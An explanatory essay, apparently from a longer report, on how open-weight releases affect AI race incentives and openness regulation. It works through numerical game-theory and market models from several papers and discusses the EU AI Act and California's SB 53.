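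### Less revenue from staying ahead

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* that open models probably reduce racing, if they affect it at all. Taylor considers one company that sells a closed model to customers who could use a free model instead. A model that cost x to train is worth f(x) dollars a day to each customer. If the free model cost x and the closed model cost a larger amount y, each customer will pay up to f(y) − f(x) a day for the closed one. With n customers over m days, the company's revenue is nm(f(y) − f(x)), which falls as the free model improves.

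Suppose there are 1,000 customers and 100 days. The company's current model is worth $5 a day to each customer, and it could train a better one worth $9. The table shows the company's revenue, before training costs, for each of three free models.

| Daily value of the free model | Revenue from the current model | Revenue from the better model | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 throughout | $300,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 |
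| $4 throughout | $100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $2 for 40 days, then $7 | $120,000 | $400,000 | $280,000 |

The upgrade is worth the same amount in the first two cases, because a better free model takes $2 a day off the price of both closed models and the difference between them stays at $4. But the better free model does matter to a company that has no model yet. If the $5 model cost $200,000 to train, the company would make a profit when the free model was worth $2 and a loss when the free model was worth $4.

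In the third case, the free model overtakes the company's current model after 40 days. Without an upgrade, the company earns $3 per customer each day until then and nothing afterwards. With the upgrade, it earns $7 per customer each day for 40 days and $2 for the other 60. If the free model improves from x to x′ after k days, and the better closed model costs z, the upgrade's gain is nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)). An upgrade that cost $350,000 to train would be worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third.

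The lost revenue in Taylor's calculation is a form of crowding out. Rivals can't charge as much for what they invent when a similar product is free. Bostrom's comparison largely set this effect aside because one developer's openness still leaves its rivals free to sell their inventions. Saint-Paul treats the lost private research as a cost, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may welcome it.

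Actual prices may not follow differences in quality so closely. Nagle, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, says closed models cost about six times as much as open ones and that most organisations don't need the small improvement they get in return. If so, some customers pay for familiarity or convenience, and a better free model may cut closed developers' revenue less than Taylor's formula predicts. Small differences in test scores may still matter a lot for some jobs. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, argued in June 2026 that coding agents, which write software with little supervision, were the first large market where customers would keep paying much more for a better model.

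### Objections to Taylor's calculation

Commenters on Taylor's post proposed several ways a free model could still encourage racing. For example, a company might want to stay ahead of the free model without advancing AI faster than necessary. Suppose it is satisfied with a lead worth $3 a day and gets no benefit from a larger one. When the free model is worth $2, the company's $5 model is good enough. When the free model improves to $4, the lead shrinks to $1 and the company has a reason to upgrade. A reply pointed out that this result requires the benefit of a larger lead to level off. A mild dislike of advancing the frontier isn't enough, because if each extra dollar of lead is simply worth somewhat less to the company, a better free model still doesn't increase the gain from upgrading.

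Prestige could have a similar effect among open developers. A developer that wants to have the best open model may release its next model sooner when a competitor overtakes it, even if it would prefer AI to advance more slowly.

Governments may also respond to an open release differently from companies. A country that considers itself too far behind to catch up might spend little on AI. If a strong open model brings its researchers close to the frontier, it may decide that competing is worthwhile. The same model could help a company catch up, but it would also reduce what the company could earn. A government may care much less about that, because it may believe that the first country with a large enough lead will gain a decisive military or economic advantage.

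Another commenter doubted that companies would respond quickly to lower expected profits, because founders of successful start-ups tend to be very confident of success. For a while, the companies might work harder to stay ahead. This objection concerns timing, and it weakens if profits stay low long enough for investors to stop funding them.

### Why both arguments can be right

Bostrom asks whether a leader has room to slow down for safety, while Taylor asks how much money a company can make by training a better model. A free model can reduce both the leader's room to slow down and the company's earnings.

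Suppose a closed company is nine months ahead, and open releases cut its lead to four. It now expects to earn less from its next model, so it chooses a smaller training run, as Taylor's argument predicts. During training it discovers a problem that would take six months to fix. If it stopped for that long, it would lose its lead, as Bostrom feared. The open releases may have slowed AI progress, but they have also left the company less room to pause.

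Which effect matters more depends on what developers are competing for. If they mainly want to sell subscriptions, lower profits may lead some to spend less or drop out, leaving fewer competitors near the front. If they believe the first developer of superintelligent AI will shape the future, lower subscription revenue does little to discourage them. Taylor's formula does not include a reward for being first.

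### When only the followers are open

Both arguments need adjusting when the leading developers are closed and only those behind them publish. Bostrom's argument about shorter leads assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, but here the leader keeps its own secret while the followers share theirs. The followers may catch up faster because they duplicate less work. But the leader can also use their ideas, and may get more out of them if it has more computing power. Its lead could therefore shrink or grow, so secrecy alone doesn't guarantee it time to pause.

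Taylor's calculation assumes that a customer's best alternative is the free model, but it may be another closed company's model. Suppose the leader's model is worth $9 a day to a customer, and a closed competitor with a model worth $8 would cut its price almost to nothing to keep its customers. The leader can then charge only about $1, whether the free model is worth $4 or $6. Better open models would make little difference to the leader's revenue until they caught up with the closed competitor's model.

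The calculation also assumes that the free model improves at the same rate whatever the closed company does. Distillation could make the free model's progress depend on the closed model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't fully close the gap. Artzi observes that if many open models depend on distillation, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

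Suppose that after 40 days the free model is always worth $1 less than the closed one. If the company keeps its $5 model, the free model rises from $2 to $4, and the company earns $180,000 over the 100 days. If it upgrades to the $9 model, the free model rises to $8, and the company earns $340,000. The upgrade therefore adds $160,000, compared with $280,000 when the free model reached $7 through its own developers' work. The company might keep its best model out of its API for a while, as Interconnects predicts, but it would lose some sales.

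If followers depend on the leader's outputs, the leader can pause more easily, because they would soon have nothing better to copy and would slow down too. But open developers that can improve through their own research would not have to slow down, and a second closed company could use the pause to take the lead.

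## A game in which developers choose whether to open

So far, the leader's secrecy and its followers' openness have been starting assumptions. Mladenovic and colleagues instead treat openness as a choice each developer makes during a race, and ask which combinations of choices are stable. In their game, developers that are behind often have a reason to publish, but the leader often doesn't, even when every developer would make more progress if they all published.

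### Positions and payoffs

Each developer has a position, a single number that measures how far its AI has advanced. Its baseline is the position it would reach through its own work alone. The developer then decides whether to open its model. Commey notes that it makes this choice while still developing the model.

Opening improves the developer's position by a fixed amount, called its own gain, through outside contributions and reputation. It also gives each rival a spillover, which can differ from rival to rival.

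Let b(i) be developer i's baseline and g(i) its own gain. Let a(i) be 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays closed, and let s(j→i) be the spillover that i gets when j opens. Then i's position p(i) and payoff u(i) are:

p(i) = b(i) + g(i)a(i) + the sum of s(j→i)a(j) over all rivals j

u(i) = p(i) − the highest p(j) among i's rivals

So a developer cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. If the leader is at 10 and the runner-up is at 8, the leader's payoff is 2 and the runner-up's is −2.

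A developer should open if its own gain is larger than the resulting rise in its best rival's position. The release can change which rival is best, so this rise may not equal the spillover to any one rival. Suppose a developer's rivals are at 9.8 and 7.5, and its release would raise the first by 2 and the second by 5. They would end up at 11.8 and 12.5, so the best rival's position would rise by 2.7, from 9.8 to 12.5.

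Spillovers from rivals' releases play no part in this condition, because the developer gets them whether or not it opens.

### An example with three developers

Suppose a leader, a middle developer and a last developer each gain 1 from opening, with these baselines and spillovers:

| | Baseline | Gives the leader | Gives the middle | Gives the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | – | 2 | 2.5 |
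| Middle | 8 | 0.6 | – | 1.5 |
| Last | 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | – |

The leader's best rival is the middle developer, no matter what anyone publishes. Opening would earn the leader 1 but give the middle developer 2, so the leader stays closed. The leader is the best rival of both other developers. Opening earns the middle developer 1 and gives the leader 0.6, while it earns the last developer 1 and gives the leader 0.3, so both open.

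The leader then reaches 10 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 10.9, the middle developer 8 + 1 + 0.8 = 9.8, and the last developer 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5.

| | Leader | Middle | Last | Total | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All closed | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 2 |
| Leader closed, others open | 10.9 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 28.2 | 1.1 |
| All open | 11.9 | 11.8 | 10 | 33.7 | 0.1 |

The middle row is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If the leader opened, its lead would shrink from 1.1 to 0.1. If the middle developer closed, its gap to the leader would grow from 1.1 to 1.5, and if the last developer closed, its gap would grow from 3.4 to 4.1. This is the only equilibrium, because each developer's choice is best whatever the other two do.

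The leader gains 0.9 here by free-riding on the others' releases. But its lead is shorter than if everyone had stayed closed, because the followers also learn from each other. A leader that cared only about its lead would prefer its rivals to publish nothing, even though it can use everything they publish.

### Why followers open and the leader doesn't

Being behind is not enough to make a developer open. If every release gave every rival the same spillover, the best rival would rise by that amount no matter who published, so all three developers would make the same choice. They would all open if the spillover were 0.8 and all stay closed if it were 1.2.

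In the example, the leader and its followers choose differently because the leader's release helps the followers more than theirs help the leader. Mladenovic and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a late or weak developer's release has little effect on the leaders. Such a developer can therefore gain by opening first if everyone starts out closed. One could check release records to see whether real followers do this.

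The assumption is more plausible for weights than for methods, because a leader with more computing power may be able to use a method better than its inventor can. If the last developer's release gave the leader 1.2 instead of 0.3, the last developer would stay closed.

A developer's position still matters because it affects which rival is the best. When the middle developer opens, it gives the last developer 1.5, which is more than it gains itself, but it can ignore this because the last developer is too far behind to become its best rival. If the last developer were almost level with the leader, the middle developer might stay closed.

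The paper also offers a simpler test that doesn't require knowing who the best rival is. A developer should open if its own gain is larger than the spillover it gives to any rival, and stay closed if its own gain is smaller than all of them. This settles the choice for the leader and the last developer, but not for the middle one, whose own gain of 1 lies between 0.6 and 1.5. (The printed formula swaps the indices, so it compares a developer's own gain with what it receives from others. Taken literally, it would have the leader open and the last developer close.)

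### Whether the equilibrium maximises progress

Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress, the sum of all positions. According to their Corollary 3, an equilibrium maximises this total if and only if each developer opens exactly when its own gain at least equals the rise in its best rival's position. Apart from ties, every equilibrium already meets this condition, so the corollary would imply that free choice always leads to the most progress possible.

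The three-developer example contradicts this. All three developers follow the rule and the total is 28.2, but it would be 33.7 if the leader opened too.

The corollary fails because a rival's progress lowers a developer's payoff but adds to total progress. When the leader opens, its payoff falls by 1 (1 − 2 = −1), while total progress rises by 5.5 (1 + 2 + 2.5). If own gains and spillovers are all positive, total progress is highest when everyone opens, so an equilibrium with even one closed developer produces less progress than is possible.

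The result still fails when payoffs are added up instead of positions. The payoffs sum to −5 when all developers are closed, −3.4 in the equilibrium and −1.9 when all are open.

The release condition and the example's equilibrium don't depend on Corollary 3, so they still hold. But the policy lesson changes, because developers left to themselves may share less than would maximise progress.

### What would make the leader open

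The leader in the example would open if it gained more than 2 from outsiders' contributions. If it gained 2.2 instead of 1, opening would bring it to 13.1 and the middle developer to 11.8. Its lead would then be 1.3, compared with 1.1 if it stayed closed.

A smaller reward could be wasted. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's lighter rules for open models don't necessarily account for developers' positions in the race. If those rules added 0.5 to each developer's own gain, nobody in the example would change their choice. The followers would get a reward for opening, which they were going to do anyway, and the leader would still lose by opening.

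Making the leader stronger doesn't change its choice either. With a baseline of 20 instead of 10, it would still gain 1 from opening and give its best rival 2, so in this game its reason for staying closed doesn't depend on the size of its lead.

### Partial openness

The paper also lets developers choose any level of openness between 0 and 1. A developer that opens halfway gets half its own gain and gives half of each spillover.

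A partial release can be better than releasing everything or nothing. Suppose a full release would gain a developer 1, raise one rival from 10 to 10.5 and raise another from 9.5 to 11. If the developer opens halfway, it gains 0.5 and both rivals reach 10.25. The top rival score rises by only 0.25, so the developer's payoff improves by 0.25. If it opens fully, it gains 1, but the top rival score also rises by 1, so its payoff doesn't improve. The developer does best by stopping when the second rival catches up with the first.

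With partial openness, an equilibrium always exists. As a developer opens further, its payoff never rises again once it has fallen, so its best choice is a single level or an unbroken range of levels. If gradual changes in its rivals' choices make its best choice jump from closed to open, every level in between is equally good at the point of the jump. A standard theorem then guarantees at least one combination in which every developer's choice is best given the others'. When developers can only be fully open or fully closed, choosing at random would be an odd way to set a release policy, but the general theory guarantees an equilibrium only if they may do so.

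Mladenovic and colleagues also prove that, in the all-or-nothing game, it is NP-hard to determine whether there is an equilibrium in which any developer opens. This means that no known method is fast for every large case, although standard software can solve small ones.

Partial openness doesn't change the outcome in the three-developer example, because the leader loses twice as much as it gains from each bit of openness. But real developers can choose which components to release instead of releasing a fixed fraction of everything, and they can look for ones that attract a lot of outside help and reveal little to rivals. If a component would gain the leader 0.6 and the middle developer 0.4, the leader would release it. Habibi (2025) observes in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that Google kept its largest models closed while releasing smaller ones, which may be a choice of this kind.

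### If developers care about more than the gap

Mladenovic and colleagues describe the race as winner-takes-all, but their payoff measures the gap between developers rather than who wins. In the example, the leader stays ahead whatever anyone publishes, so no release would matter if the race ended there and only first place counted. The gap matters more if the race continues, because a larger lead then makes the leader more likely to win.

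A developer may also value progress for its own sake, for example because a better model improves its products. Suppose its payoff is its own position minus w times its best rival's, where w is between 0 and 1. The leader would then open if w is less than 1/2, meaning that it cares less than half as much about its rival's progress as about its own. The followers would open at any w between 0 and 1. The leader's secrecy therefore depends much more than the followers' openness on the assumption that only relative position counts.

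### Several rounds

Developers in the game choose only once. Suppose instead that they play repeatedly, starting each round from the positions they reached in the last one and considering only the current round. Their own gains and the spillovers stay the same, and we can ignore in-house progress as long as it is equal for everyone.

| After round | Original leader | Middle | Last | Who opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
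| 1 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 7.5 | Middle and last |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 10 | Middle and last |
| 3 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 12.5 | Middle and last |
| 4 | 13 | 14.2 | 13.5 | Last only |

The middle developer takes the lead in round 3 and closes in round 4. By then its best rival is the developer that started last. A release would give that rival 1.5 and leave the middle developer 0.2 ahead instead of 0.7. So a developer can be open until it gets ahead and then close, without changing its mind about the value of openness.

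The original leader couldn't have saved its lead by opening, because that would have set it back another 1 in every round. However, it's unrealistic to assume that spillovers stay the same. As the original leader falls behind, the others should learn less from its releases, and once its best rival would gain less than 1 from them, the original leader would open too.

Even if the game is repeated, the followers cannot get the leader to open by threatening to close, because with these payoffs the leader does better when they close. It gets 2 when everyone is closed, 1.1 when only the followers open and 0.1 when everyone opens. The threat could work only if the leader valued the 0.9 it gets from the followers' releases more than the lead it loses because of them.

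Habibi models several periods differently, with a company that seeks profit instead of a lead. The company has a model at least as good as the best open one and owns some of the applications that use it. If it opens the model, which it can't undo, outsiders help improve it and the company's own applications benefit. If it keeps the model closed for another period, it can sell access but loses that help. Selling access is worth more when the open alternative is further behind. If there is a quality level at which the two options are worth the same, the company opens below it and stays closed above it. The proof relies on an approximation near that level, but Habibi's simulations show the same pattern more widely.

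Both models can therefore explain why a leader is closed, but Habibi's company closes because it has a long lead, whereas the length of the lead made no difference in the three-developer example. The models also differ on the last developer. In Habibi's model, outsiders would not use a release worse than the best open model, so a developer far behind would get no help by opening.

Future benefits could also make a leader more willing to open. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates a many-period model using data on 95 open models from five developers, covering July 2023 to October 2025. It finds that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and attributes the rest to what the developer learns for its later models. If the leader in the example expected its next model to gain 1.2 in this way, its own total gain would be 2.2 and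 it might open, although its rivals' next models could improve too.

That estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Jamison and Yu infer the costs of openness and its future benefits, rather than observing them, by assuming that each developer chose the level of openness that was best for it. When immediate benefits can't explain a choice, the model attributes it to future benefits. Their data also cover only open models, so the data can't show why a leader stays closed.

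### When releases overlap

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that each gain is independent of what others release, and list relaxing this as future work. But outsiders have limited time and may prefer to work on the best open model. Suppose the last developer gains 1 if its model is the only open one, but only 0.2 once the middle developer's better model is open. The last developer would then stay closed, because its release would give the leader 0.3, more than it would gain itself. Only the middle developer would open, rather than both followers.

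Overlap can also favour opening. If the middle developer could learn much of the same material from other open models, the leader's release would add less than 2. The leader would open once its release added less than 1 to its best rival's position.

### When developers don't know the gains

The game also assumes that all developers know every position, gain and spillover. Using averages in place of the true values can give the wrong answer. Suppose a developer would gain 1 by opening and has two rivals, both at 10. Its release would give one of them 1.6 and the other nothing, but nobody knows which. The developer should stay closed, because the best rival's position is certain to rise by 1.6, to 11.6. Using averages would favour opening, because each rival gains only 0.8 on average.

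Mladenovic and colleagues leave a version of the game with uncertainty to future work. They suggest that public statements could matter there if they commit a developer to some extent.

Uncertainty can affect when firms disclose their results. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and claim a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose an early success and give up if success takes too long. A firm that succeeds late hides its solution because it expects its rival to give up soon.

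The two firms start out equal, so one can become secretive over time without having started ahead. But this result depends on the reward for disclosing first, which is more like the reward for patenting an invention than for releasing weights. The order reverses in another model Song and Zhao describe, where a solution becomes more valuable while its owner works on it. In that model, firms hide their results at first and disclose them later.

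When developers don't know how advanced their rivals are, they have another reason for secrecy, because publishing may reveal their own progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies laboratories that discover a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival that sees the warning may conclude that the laboratory is advanced and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others.

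The warnings in Ding's analysis contain no weights or technical instructions, so the analysis doesn't directly predict who will release an AI model. But weights reveal a developer's progress more plainly than a warning does, so a similar concern could discourage a leader from publishing them. Ding's result also requires that the rival can still catch up. If the rival were too far behind to catch up, news of the lead would discourage it, and the leader might want to publish evidence of its progress.

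### When closed models leak

In the game, rivals get nothing from a closed developer, but in practice they may copy some of its abilities through distillation. The leader would then give up less by opening. If the middle developer could already get 1.2 of the 2 units by copying, a release would add only 0.8, and the leader would gain by opening.

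## Models with customers, prices and disclosure rules

Developers in the release game compete for position and have no customers, so they can't respond to a rival or a new law by changing a price. Two other models add a company that pays to use an AI model and adapts it for its own users. In one, the developer chooses its openness and its price together, and a law that forces it to be more open can lead it to charge more. In the other, a regulator decides how open an AI model must be to count as open, and the developer decides whether to meet that standard.

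### An incumbent, an entrant and an app company

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) describes a two-period market. In period 1, an incumbent developer sells access to its model to an app company, which adapts the model for a product such as a coding assistant. In period 2, a second developer (the entrant) offers a competing model, and the app company chooses between the two models.

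Openness here includes anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as downloadable weights, documentation, tools and generous licence terms. An open developer can still charge for running the model on its own servers, as Alibaba does with Qwen.

An incumbent that opens its model makes it cheaper to adapt now, but also lowers the cost of adapting an entrant's model later. For example, DeepSeek built one of its smaller models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the same fine-tuning software supports both. A company that had set up this software for Qwen could reuse some of that work if it switched to DeepSeek.

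Experience has the opposite effect. As the app company's engineers use the incumbent's model, they learn where it fails and how to test it, and much of this knowledge may be useless with another model. The paper calls the strength of this learning k.

Let R be the app company's revenue per unit of use, w the fee it pays per unit, x the model's openness and Q the effort it puts into adapting the model. Use equals effort, and adapting the model costs Q²/(1 + x). The company chooses the effort that maximises (R − w)Q − Q²/(1 + x), which is:

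Q = (1 + x)(R − w)/2

So the company does more work on its product if the fee is lower or the model is more open.

In period 2, experience divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by 1 + kQ, where Q is the effort from period 1. The incumbent's earlier openness divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + x. Both developers are otherwise fully open by then, because they face no later competition. The entrant always charges the low fee, and the incumbent has to match it to keep the app company as a customer. The app company therefore stays with the incumbent if kQ is at least x.

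Opening up raises both sides of this comparison, but it raises x faster than kQ. Cutting the period-1 fee leads the company to use the model more and learn more about it, which raises only kQ.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In one of the paper's examples, R is 5, the fee can be either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can range from 0 to 1.5. The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering.

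With Harvest, the incumbent charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts losing the customer. It earns 7.8 in period 1 and nothing in period 2. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits its openness so that the customer stays. With Dominate, it charges the low fee, which builds the customer's experience and lets the incumbent be more open without losing the customer.

Harvest is most profitable up to k = 0.192, Defend from 0.192 to 0.237, and Dominate above 0.237. The table gives results computed from the paper's formulas for four values of k. Welfare is the sum of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users.

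| k | Strategy | Period-1 fee | Period-1 openness | Period-1 effort | Welfare | Welfare if the law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.9 | 133.8 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When the customer learns little, the incumbent could keep the customer only by being very closed, and would lose too much in period-1 sales. At k = 0.2, keeping the customer is just worthwhile, because the incumbent earns 4.2 in period 1 and 3.7 in period 2 under Defend, slightly more in total than under Harvest. It therefore cuts its openness from 1.5 to 0.33. As learning strengthens further, the customer has more to lose by switching, so the incumbent can open up again.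 Once it also cuts its fee, the customer uses the model so much that the incumbent can be almost fully open.

The incumbent restricts openness here only to avoid losing the app company as a customer. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent would choose full openness if it owned the app company and could make that company keep using the incumbent's model.

### The openness trap

Now suppose a law requires the incumbent to be fully open, and k is 0.26. Even at the low fee, the app company's effort would be 2.5 × 4.5/2 = 5.6, so kQ would be 1.46. That is less than the required openness of 1.5, so the customer would leave in period 2 whatever the incumbent charged. The incumbent no longer has a reason to keep the fee low to build up the customer's experience, so it raises the fee to 2.5.

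| | Incumbent chooses | Law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| Period-1 fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Effort in period 1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Effort in period 2 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Incumbent's profit | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 7.0 |
| App company's profit | 42.7 | 35.5 |
| Benefit to users | 106.6 | 103.8 |

In period 2, the app company does slightly better work with the entrant's model, which the incumbent's disclosures have made easier to adapt. This adds 8.4 to welfare. But the higher fee in period 1 reduces welfare by 13.0, so the law lowers welfare overall, and only the entrant gains. Xu and colleagues call this net loss an openness trap.

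The law reduces welfare in only a small part of the example, when k is between 0.257 and 0.267. It has no effect under Harvest. At k = 0.2, it nearly triples welfare, because an incumbent using Defend already charges the high fee and cannot raise its price further. When k is above 0.267, the incumbent could keep its customer even if it were fully open, so the law wouldn't cause it to give up.

### When the trap disappears

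The trap depends on the customer's experience being almost useless with another model. Xu and colleagues let some of that experience carry over to other models, with its own coefficient. In the example, the trap disappears once this coefficient exceeds about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the highest value of k considered. If engineers learn even a little that helps them with any model, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the customer by charging a low fee.

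The trap also disappears if the incumbent's disclosures are less useful for adapting the entrant's model. In the example, it can't occur if they are at most two-thirds as useful as the main model assumes. The incumbent may still restrict its openness in that case, so a developer's secrecy doesn't by itself show that compulsory openness would backfire.

Other costs can change the result. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25, compulsory openness lowers welfare at k = 0.26, but it raises welfare if each unit of use also costs the app company 0.25 for expenses such as computing. If the entrant must pay to enter the market, the incumbent may limit its openness to keep the entrant out. For entry costs between about 2.8 and 7.0 in the original example, compulsory openness always raises welfare because it ends a monopoly. Smaller entry costs make the trap slightly more likely because the law then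 leads the entrant to spend money on entering.

Xu and colleagues leave out self-hosting and competing hosts, so the price rise is doubtful for models with published weights. A developer can't easily charge five times as much for hosted access if customers can run the model themselves or buy it from another cloud provider. The trap is more plausible if a law forces a developer to publish documentation and tools while its weights stay private.

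Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.185, and the government pays 0.5 towards each unit of use. The extra demand makes a high fee more attractive to the incumbent, which switches from Dominate to Defend. It raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the app company pays 2.0 even after the subsidy. Openness falls from 0.64 to 0.38, and the app company's period-1 effort from 3.4 to 2.1.

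### A threshold and a penalty

Laws usually don't require developers to be open, but they may offer lighter rules to those that are, so someone has to decide what counts as open. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies this decision with one developer and one app company. The regulator announces an openness threshold between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and a penalty for models below it. The two companies agree on how to share revenue, the developer chooses how open its model will be, and the app company then improves the model.

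Let a be the model's performance before the app company improves it and A its performance afterwards. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and c is the cost of hosting. At openness x, its payoff is:

(εx + δ(1 − x))A − ax − c(1 − x)A − the penalty, if x is below the threshold

As the developer makes its model more open, it gains reputation in place of revenue, and the app company takes over hosting. The ax term is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely, which is higher for stronger models. Openness also raises A, because the app company can improve an open model more cheaply.

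The next table compares a weak model with a strong one. The paper gives the results for the weak model and for the strong model without a rule. The last column follows from the paper's formulas.

| | Weak model, no rule | Weak model, with rule | Strong model, no rule | Strong model, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting performance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | – | 0.6 | – | 0.5 |
| Penalty | – | 0.05 | – | 0.9 |
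| Openness chosen | About 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Final performance | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| App company's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With the weak model, both companies gain from a rule that penalises the developer for keeping the model closed. The app company can afford to give the developer 97% of closed-model revenue if the developer opens the model. But without a penalty, a developer promised 97% would earn more by keeping the model closed (0.092 instead of 0.058), so the app company would foresee this and refuse the deal. Any penalty above about 0.035 makes opening the better choice for the developer, so the app company can agree to the deal.

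(The paper also prints a general formula for the smallest penalty that works, but the formula treats final performance as the same whether or not the developer opens the model. In this example it gives more than 0.1, although the paper's own calculation has the developer complying at 0.05.)

The strong model already earns a lot without improvements, so its developer gives up much more by opening it. The developer would meet a threshold of 0.5 only if the penalty for not doing so were about 0.88 or more, which is close to the model's whole value. If it complies, the app company gains a little, the developer loses most of its payoff, and their combined payoff falls by about a third. At a threshold of 0.6, the developer would lose money by complying, so it would stay closed or, if the penalty were high enough, leave the market.

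Regulators therefore need different policies for weak and strong models. A small penalty can make a weak model's developer comply, and the regulator can then get more openness by raising the threshold, up to a point. A strong model's developer may treat the same penalty as a business expense and keep the model closed. Raising the threshold does nothing in that case, so the regulator would have to raise the penalty or lower the threshold.

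Some evidence suggests that openness is worth less to the developer of a strong model. Among the open models Jamison and Yu studied, the more open ones usually attracted more developers to build on them, but this advantage shrank as model quality rose. It reversed above about 0.43 on a quality index where the best model scored 0.58. They suggest this is because larger models are too expensive for many people to run themselves.

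Qiu and colleagues also compare their results with real releases and find that better models tended to have more closed components. But their data end in 2024, and their table lists Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed although both have downloadable weights. More recently, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models, so developers evidently can have reasons to open a strong model other than avoiding a regulator's penalty.

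### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models resemble this threshold. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but the Act exempts those that release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights. Every developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to Qiu and colleagues, a developer that makes money from the model loses the exemption. A developer that sells hosted access to a free model, as Alibaba does, would therefore lose it if those sales count as making money from the model.

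The EU kept these duties when it amended the Act in 2026. The law firm CMS (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

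In Qiu and colleagues' terms, the penalty for staying closed is the cost of the extra paperwork. That cost could matter to a small developer but is probably minor for a company with billions in revenue. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of the strongest models would need the largest incentive to open up, but the Act gives them almost none, because they would have to do the paperwork even if they published their weights.

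The Act is also unlikely to cause an openness trap. Technical documentation goes to regulators and customers, so it won't necessarily help competitors much. The training-data summary is public, but it contains no tools that an app company could reuse with another model.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, has applied since 1 January 2026, though some provisions start later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Developers who publish their models' weights are not exempt. The law covers models above a computing threshold and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue (MultiState, 2025).

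Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the California law creates no new liability for harms. The law also doesn't require developers to publish their weights, training data or methods, so it does little to make a closed model easier to adapt or copy. It does require them to share more about how they manage risks, the area where Anthropic and OpenAI already disclosed the most.

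### Rules that bind only some developers

A law may apply to developers based in a place or to anyone who sells there. The EU AI Act covers models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. California's SB 53 reaches many leading developers partly because so many are based there. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. A Chinese developer that only posts weights online may be much harder to regulate.

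Whether a partial disclosure rule reduces asymmetry depends on which developers it binds. If the United States required its closed developers to publish their weights, they would be sharing with the Chinese developers whose models they can already download. In a country whose developers already publish, the same rule would change nothing at first, but it would prevent them from withholding their weights later, even if foreign rivals had stopped publishing.

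A rule like the one Qiu and colleagues study could deepen the asymmetry even within one country. A modest penalty might persuade developers of weak models to open them while developers of strong models kept theirs closed. The strong developers, at home and abroad, could then use the weaker developers' releases without publishing anything themselves.

SB 53, by contrast, makes the sharing of safety information more one-sided, because developers outside its reach can read what Californian companies publish about safety without publishing the same. The law could still be worthwhile, since a rival that copies a good safety practice may make its own model less dangerous.

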